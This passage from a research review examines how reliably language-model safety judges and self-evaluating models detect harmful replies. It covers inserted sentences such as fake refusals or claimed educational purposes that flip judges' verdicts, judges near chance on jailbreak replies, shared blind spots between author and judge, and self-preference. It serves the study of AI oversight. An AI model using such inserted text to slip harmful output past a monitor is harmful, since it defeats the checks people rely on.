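Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also combined judges into panels that decided by majority vote. A panel of five smaller models agreed with people 70% of the time, more than any of its members alone and only one percentage point less than a panel of larger models. The most robust panel combined Command R Plus, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, partly because the last two favoured answers in opposite positions. Apologies and the order of the answers still affected its verdicts. The researchers chose its members using results from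 the same tests, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

### One sentence can fool one judge and not another

Judging replies one at a time reduces the problem for most current judges. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) added fixed sentences to 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals, leaving the original text unchanged. They then counted how often each of eight judges changed a correct verdict.

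GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe" when a brief refusal came before the harmful text. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.4%. Random variation can't explain GPT-4o-mini's result, because rerunning the same input changed only 0.5% of its verdicts. Taking the majority of three verdicts reduced the flips only to 18.2%.

A shorter grading prompt, with instructions to ignore tone and grade only the harmful content, cut GPT-4o-mini's flips from 19.9% to 1.7%. The original prompt already included the rule that a refusal followed by harmful details is unsafe. A developer who finds this kind of weakness may therefore be able to fix much of it by changing the prompt, without using a larger model.

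Training a model as a guard didn't reliably stop added sentences from changing its verdicts. Llama Guard 4, which has 12B parameters, changed 12.3% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts when an added sentence claimed an educational purpose. No added sentence changed more than 1.2% of gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's verdicts, which is less than they varied on a rerun. The 20B model is larger, but it also comes from a different company and reasons before giving a verdict, so the comparison is weak evidence for an effect of size.

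Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence such as a false refusal adds a claim to the reply. They found that adding only a change in tone, such as a disclaimer or a moral comment, had little effect on the language-model judges. GPT-4o-mini changed 2.1% of its correct verdicts, Llama Guard 4 changed 1.7%, and the others changed 0.6% or less.

### Rewording the safety policy

A judge's verdict should depend on what its policy means, not on how it is worded. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, using records of AI agents' actions. They first posted the study in May 2026 and later added a larger judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though its parameter count is unpublished.

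The researchers rewrote the policy by rearranging its grammar, replacing words with synonyms or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that each rewrite kept the policy's meaning on six points, including scope and exceptions. As a control, they switched between a strict policy and a lenient one, which should change some verdicts.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on a rerun | Extra changes after rewording | Extra changes after moving exceptions | Changes from strict to lenient policy |
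|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

The third column averages over the three kinds of rewrite, and the third and fourth columns both subtract the changes on a rerun. Moving the exceptions caused the most trouble for Claude and DeepSeek, even when the exceptions had nothing to do with the case. Gemini often gave unreadable answers, and its figure could be as high as 26.6% if those count as changed verdicts.

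The judges tested by Weng and colleagues clearly responded much more to changes in a policy's meaning than to changes in its wording. Relaxing the policy changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost always from unsafe to safe. Rewording it changed at most 7.6% of verdicts on average, beyond the share that changed when the same test was rerun. Rewording is therefore a source of error, but these figures seem to contradict the paper's conclusion that judges react to meaningful and meaningless changes with "comparable strength".

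GPT-5.6 Sol showed no extra changes after rewording. This is encouraging for larger judges, but the researchers tested only one larger judge, on 200 records. When they tried a second policy on the four smaller judges, the ranking reversed. GPT-5.4-mini went from the least sensitive to the most, with 6.1% extra changes, while Claude Haiku fell to 0.5%. GPT-5.6 Sol might also do worse under a different policy.

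The researchers nevertheless call GPT-5.6 Sol "fragile" and give it a score of 0.54 out of 1. The whole deduction comes from the finding that, of the verdicts that changed after any rewrite, 31% were on clear cases where the rewrite had kept the policy's meaning. But changes spread at random would give about 30%, since three of the five kinds of rewrite kept the meaning, if about half the cases were clear, as in the main sample (3/5 × 1/2). The researchers also didn't subtract rerun variation from the 31%. The figure may show that GPT-5.6 Sol is inconsistent on clear cases, but it doesn't show that rewording is the cause.

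Judges may be worse at applying a new definition of harm than a stricter or more lenient version of a familiar one. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general and safety-trained judges with definitions that departed from common safety rules, for example by no longer treating sexual content as unsafe. The judges mostly continued to apply their existing standards of safety.

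These results are compatible with those of Weng and colleagues, whose strict and lenient policies covered the same kinds of risk. Half of the cases in the main sample were also ambiguous, and a judge can change its verdict on such cases without going against much of its training. A judge that responds to the word "strict" may still not follow a company's unusual rules.

Judges were better at using new facts. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 prompts with recent slang or events that the judges probably hadn't seen in training. Explaining the unfamiliar terms raised F1 by 0.06 on average and brought some less powerful models, including a 70B Llama, close to GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the gap between smaller and larger judges may therefore come from a lack of knowledge that a developer can supply in the prompt.

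### When judges do little better than guessing

Replies to jailbreaks can differ a lot from the texts used to train and validate a judge. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested four trained judges on replies from four open models with 1B to 32B parameters. The prompts were 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, sent directly or through one of several automated attacks. People rated 6,642 replies from 1 to 5 for how far the model had complied, and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

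They then balanced the harmful and harmless replies, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges' average accuracy was only slightly better (the paper gives both 53% and 57%). Accuracy varied with the attack, the model that wrote the reply and the kind of harm, and these effects interacted. On replies to direct requests, for instance, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time when Llama-3.1-8B had written them and 58% when a 27B Gemma model had.

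Changing the blocking threshold wouldn't have helped much. On Llama's replies, the judge JailJudge scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack, compared with 50% for random scores.

These near-chance results come only from replies that another judge had flagged as harmful before people labelled them. People rated 1,437 of these 6,642 replies, or 22%, as harmful. The screening removed the obvious refusals that judges usually get right, so accuracy across all replies could be much higher. For example, if a judge is right on 9,000 obvious refusals and on 55% of another 1,000 replies that were flagged, its overall accuracy is 95.5%, but a study of only the flagged replies would report 55%.

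The screening may explain more of the poor performance than the attacks do, because accuracy was also close to chance on replies to direct requests, which contained no manipulation. A fairer test of the attacks' effect would also need human labels for a random sample of the replies that the screening judge rated safe.

Flagged replies determine an attack's reported success rate. Researchers often try an attack many times and count it as successful if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm in 1,000 harmless replies is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false alarms in one comparison of attacks, and the attack with the highest reported success rate then had the lowest.

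The study can't show whether larger judges would be more robust, because the researchers didn't compare judges by size. They varied only the size of the models that wrote the replies, and found replies from smaller models slightly harder to judge.

Combining the four judges didn't solve the problem either, because they often made the same mistakes. On replies that the other three got wrong, a judge's accuracy fell well below 50%, in one case to 17%. It wouldn't have fallen if their mistakes were independent. A panel can cancel out opposite biases, as with the order of replies in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, but it can't correct mistakes that most of its members share.

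### How 78% agreement hid a missing label

A judge can agree with another judge on most replies and still miss every harmful one. *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026), an independent researcher's preprint, gives an example. Bin Safi combined 100 harmful requests with nine published kinds of jailbreak and collected 900 replies from a 12B Gemma model. Eight judges labelled each reply "refuse", "evasive", "comply" or "gibberish". The reference label was the majority of three answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

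Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the reference on 702 of the 900 replies, or 78.0%. The two judges used the labels as follows.

| Label | Reference | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 644 | 720 |
| Evasive | 121 | 180 |
| Comply | 128 | 0 |
| Gibberish | 7 | 0 |

Of the 128 replies labelled "comply" in the reference, Llama classified 96 as evasive and 32 as refusals. The attack success rate was zero by Llama's labels and 14.2% by the reference labels.

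The high agreement came mostly from refusals. The label counts imply that about 630 of the 702 matches were refusals and about 70 were evasive replies. A judge that always answered "refuse" would have agreed with the reference 71.6% of the time, only 6.4 percentage points less than Llama.

Kappa was lower but still didn't reveal the problem. Given how often each judge used each label, they would agree by chance on 59.9% of replies, so

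kappa = (0.780 − 0.599) / (1 − 0.599) = 0.451.

That kappa looks like moderate agreement because it also reflects how well refusals are separated from evasive replies. When replies are judged only on whether the model complied, Llama's recall and kappa are zero, though its accuracy is 85.8% because it is right about the 772 replies that did not comply.

| Judge | Total parameters | Agreement with reference | "Comply" labels | Reference's 128 "comply" replies also labelled "comply" |
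|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8B | 78.0% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9B | 73.7% | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 83.2% | 51 | 42 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70B | 87.0% | 67 | 60 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 21B | 87.3% | 164 | 119 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117B | 87.7% | 161 | 121 |
| Claude Opus 5 | not published | 84.4% | 179 | 117 |

The same three small judges missed most of the "comply" replies in three further sets of 900, which used other models or requests. Mistral-7B, which Bin Safi tested on two of the four sets, had the same problem. But another 7B model made the opposite error, labelling 435 replies "comply" in a set where the reference count was 152.

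The wording of the labels probably contributed to the small judges' errors. The instructions listed fiction and general overviews as signs of an evasive reply, but some of the jailbreaks led models to give harmful answers in those forms. The small judges seem to have reacted to the form, although they were told to judge the substance. They also had to answer in a single word. Bin Safi didn't test small guard models, a simple harmful-or-harmless question, or letting the small judges write out their reasoning, so any of these might avoid the problem. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard-20b did avoid it, labelling 159 of the Gemma replies "comply".

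### The withdrawn claim about size

In an earlier version, Bin Safi ranked the judges by parameter count, but withdrew the claim that their ranking follows size because the gpt-oss results contradicted it. The 21B gpt-oss model labelled 18.2% of the Gemma replies "comply", and the 117B model labelled 17.9%. Both found nearly all of the replies that the reference labelled "comply".

That was reasonable, but the pair is a weak test of whether size matters. Both are mixture-of-experts models that use 3.6B and 5.1B parameters at a time, so they differ much less than their total sizes suggest. Both also reason before answering, which may help more than extra parameters. In the Llama family, the 70B model found 60 of the 128 replies and the 8B model found none, though the two come from different releases.

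Which gpt-oss model is better also depends on the standard. The larger one agreed more often with the reference on all four sets of replies, by 6.1 points on one of them. But the reference may apply the "comply" label too rarely. Four human annotators labelled samples from two of the sets, and their labels suggest that about 28% of the Gemma replies complied, compared with 15% under the reference labels for the same sample. The smaller 21B model was slightly closer to the human figure.

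The human sample is too small to settle this. Only 89 of the Gemma replies had usable human labels, and the 95% range for the share that complied runs from 19% to 41%. The annotators' instructions also differed somewhat from the models', which could explain some of the gap. The annotators counted a reply as complying if it gave the user what they had asked for "even briefly", while the models were told to require specific and actionable information.

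Counting how often a judge uses each label is an easy way to catch the most obvious failures. Bin Safi proposes flagging a judge for inspection if it uses a reasonably common label at most a third as often as other competent judges do. This would have caught Llama's missing "comply" label without any human labels. It wouldn't catch a judge that uses each label about as often as it should but applies it to the wrong replies.

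## Models judging their own outputs

Most of the judges so far assessed replies that a different model had written. In self-evaluation, the same model writes the reply and judges it, using a different prompt for each task. A developer therefore needs only one model, and the judge has all the knowledge that went into the reply. But it also has the same gaps in knowledge and habits of style, so it may miss mistakes in the reply.

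Suppose a model receives 1,000 harmful requests, misses the harm in 10% of them and writes 100 harmful replies. A judge that also misses 10% of harms then checks those replies. If the judge's misses are unrelated to the model's, it passes 10 of the replies, which is 1% of the original requests. If the judge misses exactly the same harms as the model, it passes all 100.

Most real cases probably lie in between. If author and judge each miss a share p of harms, and κ is the kappa between their misses, the share that both miss is

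p² + κp(1 − p).

With p at 0.10 and κ at 0.5, this rate is 5.5%. It would be only 3% with an outside judge that missed 30% of harms independently of the author. A less accurate judge can therefore be a better check if it makes different mistakes.

### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

Self-evaluation is easiest to study on questions with known answers. Kadavath and colleagues had base models of 800M to 52B parameters answer trivia questions, solve maths problems, fill in missing words and write short programs. They then asked each model about its own answers:

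1. The model answers a question, with some randomness so that repeated attempts can differ.
2. A new prompt shows the question with a "proposed answer" and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false.
3. The probability of (A) is P(True), the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is correct.

Larger models were better at evaluating their own answers on almost every task. Answers that the 52B model rated more than 50% likely to be true, a probability called P(True), were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this difference grew with model size.

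Models also tended to rate their own answers as plausible. With a fixed prompt, the 52B model gave almost all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above 50%, including the wrong ones. Right answers still generally got higher values, so P(True) was useful for ranking answers but not as a probability. Putting 20 worked examples in the prompt mainly improved the probabilities.

This may be favouritism, or a model's own mistakes may be hard for it to spot because they lie at the limit of its knowledge. Kadavath and colleagues also had models of each size judge answers from models of other sizes. Every model judged answers from smaller models more accurately than answers from larger ones. Larger models were better judges, even of their own answers. Part of the difficulty for a large model is therefore that its wrong answers are more convincing.

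Models were considerably better at judging one of their own answers to a short question when they first saw five answers they had given to it. If a model names Thomas Jefferson twice as the third US president and James Monroe only once, the disagreement is a reason to doubt Monroe. The gain was smaller for programs and long maths solutions, perhaps because two long answers rarely match. The method can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time, because the repetition makes the wrong answer look right.

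### Self-evaluation in smaller models

*Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence* (Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler, September 2026) found much less benefit from size in newer models. The study tested five models on general, academic and medical questions. It measured how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, which would be 50% if confidence were random. Each cell below gives the share of right answers, then this ranking score with P(True) as the confidence measure.

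| Model | General (TruthfulQA) | Academic (MMLU) | Medical (MedMCQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, size not published | 65% / 71% | 56% / 62% | 42% / 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60% / 51% | 60% / 51% | 40% / 50% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% / 73% | 48% / 66% | 31% / 67% |
| Gemma 4 E4B, 4B effective | 48% / 71% | 38% / 67% | 19% / 67% |
| Ministral 3, 3B | 36% / 57% | 35% / 67% | 20% / 65% |

The small models were much less accurate than GPT-4.1, but on most of these tests their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as GPT-4.1's did. The 120B model's confidence did no better than chance, possibly because the model normally reasons before answering, whereas P(True) depends on a single letter.

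Kapikiran and colleagues conclude that the quality of self-assessed confidence is stable across model sizes. They base this on the best of nine scoring methods for each model and dataset, which hides the 120B model's failure. That model's best scores came from the probabilities of the words in its original answers, without any self-evaluation.

The results don't show that a 3B model judges as well as a large one. Each model assessed only its own answers, and Kadavath and colleagues found that small models' answers are easier to judge. The five models also come from different families, so differences in training could hide an effect of size.

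Ranking answers well by confidence is of limited use when most of them are wrong. Ministral answered 20% of the medical questions correctly. Even if all its right answers were in the half it was most confident about, only 40% of that half would be right.

### How far this carries over to harm

Neither study measured judgements of harm. Kapikiran and colleagues asked their models whether an answer was "factual, informative, unbiased, and safe", but checked only whether it was correct.

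Self-evaluation may at first work better for harm than for factual errors. A model that gets a fact wrong usually lacks the knowledge to do better, but an assistant trained only to be helpful may write a harmful reply that it would easily recognise as harmful if asked, as with the advice on stealing from a grocery store. Further training removes many of these easy cases, so the model is less likely to recognise the harmful replies that remain.

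Showing the judge several of its own replies would probably help less with judging harm than with judging facts. Agreement between replies is evidence that a fact is right, but not that the replies are safe, since a model could give the same recipe for a poison every time.

### Criticising and revising harmful replies

Bai and colleagues had their helpful assistant criticise its own harmful reply under a randomly chosen principle, then rewrite it to remove the harm, repeating both steps up to four times. The prompts included worked examples because the model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision.

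The first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later ones sometimes removed a little more. Preference models trained on human choices scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. These scores are a useful outside check, although Bai and colleagues warn that they become less reliable as they get higher.

The 52B model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, yet the revisions were generally less harmful than the original replies. Writing a critique before revising helped mainly the small models, perhaps because they need to write down a problem before they can fix it.

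A wrong critique can lead to a good revision because the revision request also includes an instruction to remove anything harmful. A good revision is therefore weak evidence that the model judged its original reply correctly.

Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, repeated the method on four open models with 7B to 9B parameters. They used versions with suppressed refusals, so that existing safety training wouldn't hide the effect of self-critique. Each model answered 90 HarmBench prompts, criticised its answers and revised them. HarmBench's classifier then judged the results.

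Most of the models cut their rate of harmful replies by more than half. A Llama-based DeepSeek-R1 model, which writes out its reasoning, improved the most. Qwen2.5-7B improved only a little because it often missed the harm when writing its critique, and it sometimes made a reply more harmful. Other failed revisions added a warning but left the harmful content in place.

Qwen's result is surprising because the ordinary version of the model was the only one with 8B parameters or fewer to pass Biskupski and Kleber's first round as a judge of supplied texts. Qwen may be worse at judging its own replies, or suppressing its refusals may have damaged its ability to recognise harm. Testing both versions on their own replies and on supplied texts would separate these explanations.

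The study probably overstates what self-critique achieves. The revision prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful questions, which gave the models a second chance to refuse even when the critique was wrong. All 90 prompts were harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored perfectly. With only 15 prompts in each category of harm, the margin of error for a category can reach 25 points.

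### Following a norm and judging by it

A model can also try to avoid harm while writing, without judging a finished reply. *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Ganguli, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested this with assistants of 810M to 175B parameters. In one test, a question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. Asking the 175B model to avoid stereotypes cut its bias score by about 43%, and having it also write out its reasoning cut the score by 84%.

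Ganguli and colleagues conclude that the ability to reduce bias when instructed to emerges at 22B parameters. But smaller models had bias scores close to zero without the instruction, so they had little measurable bias to reduce. A model that guesses at random also scores about zero, because its mistakes go against stereotypes as often as they follow them.

Their pronoun test is better evidence for the 22B figure. Without the instruction, models of every size used female pronouns more often for occupations with a higher share of women, with a correlation of about 0.6. The instruction weakened this correlation only in models with 22B or more parameters.

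A model can respond to an instruction without applying it correctly. When asked whether to admit law students to a class, the 175B model was 3 percentage points less likely to admit a Black student than an otherwise identical white one. When also told to ignore race and to reason before answering, it was 7 points more likely to admit the Black student. A model judging these decisions would need to recognise that race affected them in both cases.

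Models may need fewer parameters to judge text by a norm than to follow that norm. Ganguli and colleagues describe earlier work in which models of up to 11B parameters could identify toxicity and stereotypes in their own text, and larger models were more accurate. The 22B figure is therefore not a minimum size for judging harm.

### Noticing a flaw without describing it

A model may also detect a problem that its written critique leaves out. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to write summaries, say whether a summary had a flaw, and describe the flaw (*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, 2022). Larger models were better at criticising their own summaries, even though the flaws in those summaries were harder to find. But the researchers saw no clear sign that the models' ability to describe flaws was catching up with their ability to detect them.

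If the same is true of harm, someone who reads only a judge's explanation could miss a problem that shows up in its yes-or-no probabilities. Qwen's poor critiques might also partly reflect a failure to describe harm. Chacón Menke and Tan could have tested this by also asking for a simple verdict.

The same experiments are evidence that a model can notice many of its own mistakes. People found flaws in 54% of the model's summaries on their own and in 78% when they could read critiques from the model that had written them. The extra criticism was not just nit-picking, because in a related test with deliberately misleading summaries by people, the summaries' writers considered 73% of critiques valid without this help and 71% with it.

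### Favouring similar models

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over other text, from self-recognition, its ability to tell the two apart. A model can favour its own text without recognising it, perhaps because it gives familiar phrasing a high probability. Hiding which model wrote each reply wouldn't prevent this.

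A judge that prefers its own replies may be right, so researchers need human labels and at least two models to measure the bias. Suppose model A misses 14% of its own harmful replies and 8% of model B's, while B misses 10% of each. A's miss rate is four points higher than B's on A's replies and two points lower on B's replies. That six-point swing suggests a bias of about three points per model. If researchers compared only A's two figures, they could mistake a difference in how subtle the replies are for bias.

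*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also favour other models that make similar mistakes. Nine judges marked free-text answers to 8,707 difficult exam questions without an answer key. The researchers measured similarity separately, on multiple-choice versions of the questions. They used a variant of kappa that compares the average chance that two models would pick the same option with the agreement their accuracy alone would produce.

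Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice questions (51% against 41%). For all nine judges, a model's similarity to the judge predicted higher marks even after controlling for accuracy. The partial correlation between similarity and marks was 0.65 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.45 for Llama-3.1-70B. It also fell with size among the Qwen judges, but was 0.65 for both Gemma judges (9B and 27B).

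Goel and colleagues compare this to interviewers who favour candidates like themselves. A simpler explanation is that a judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it accepts wrong answers that it would also have given. If so, giving the judge the correct answers should help more than disguising the style of the replies. A detailed policy could similarly help a judge assess harm, though it would not supply facts the judge lacks.

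Having models judge their own outputs may be only a small problem when they are assessing harm. The agreement figures in *Chain of Risk* showed little sign of mistakes that only models make, though the sample was small.

### Better models with more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models on two sets of knowledge and reasoning questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even though each pair compared came from different developers. The trend was stronger among instruction-trained models, which people usually use as judges. It may not hold as strongly for judgements of harm, which the questions didn't test.

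If it does hold, growing similarity could cancel much of the benefit of greater accuracy. Suppose the author and judge each go from missing 10% of harms to 5%, while the kappa between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The share of harms that both miss would fall only from 3.7% to 3.1%. If their misses were independent, that share would fall from 1% to 0.25%.

Similarity may also limit what a model can learn from another's labels. Goel and colleagues trained 7B to 9B models on labels from 1B to 3B models and found larger gains when the two models' mistakes were less similar. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, exceeding the 79.2% accuracy of the models that supplied the labels. These were ordinary language tasks, but the result suggests that a developer who trains an assistant on its own judgements gives up some useful information.

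### Outside judges, panels and human audits

Using a judge from another model family is the easiest remedy, and probably loses little accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues trained two 12B models to predict which trivia questions they could answer. One model's average predicted probability of answering correctly was 46% on questions that only it got right and 41% on questions that only the other got right. A model therefore seems to predict its own mistakes mostly from how hard the question is, which another model can also estimate.

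An outside judge still misses the harms that most models miss, as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 apparently did in the KT experiments. Models with different brand names may also make the same mistakes. For example, the DeepSeek model in Chacón Menke and Tan's study was built on Llama, so a Llama model would be a poor choice of outside judge for it.

Panels that decide by majority vote have the same limit. Blocking a reply if any judge objects catches more harm but adds false alarms. Three judges that each wrongly flag 5% of harmless replies could together block up to 15% of them.

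Human audits can find mistakes that all the models share if people check replies the judge confidently passed as well as the doubtful ones. In the opening example, if author and judge miss the same harms, a tenth of the replies that pass are harmful. A random sample of 20 passed replies would include at least one harmful reply 88% of the time. People also miss flaws, and help from a model only partly corrects this. When Saunders and colleagues planted flaws in summaries, people found 27% of them alone and 45% with the model's critiques.

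Audits of ordinary traffic are much less likely to find the problem. If 1% of requests are harmful, the same blind spot affects one reply in 1,000, and a sample of 20 would have about a 2% chance of including an affected reply. Auditing only the replies to requests that a model has flagged as risky would miss the risky requests the model failed to flag.
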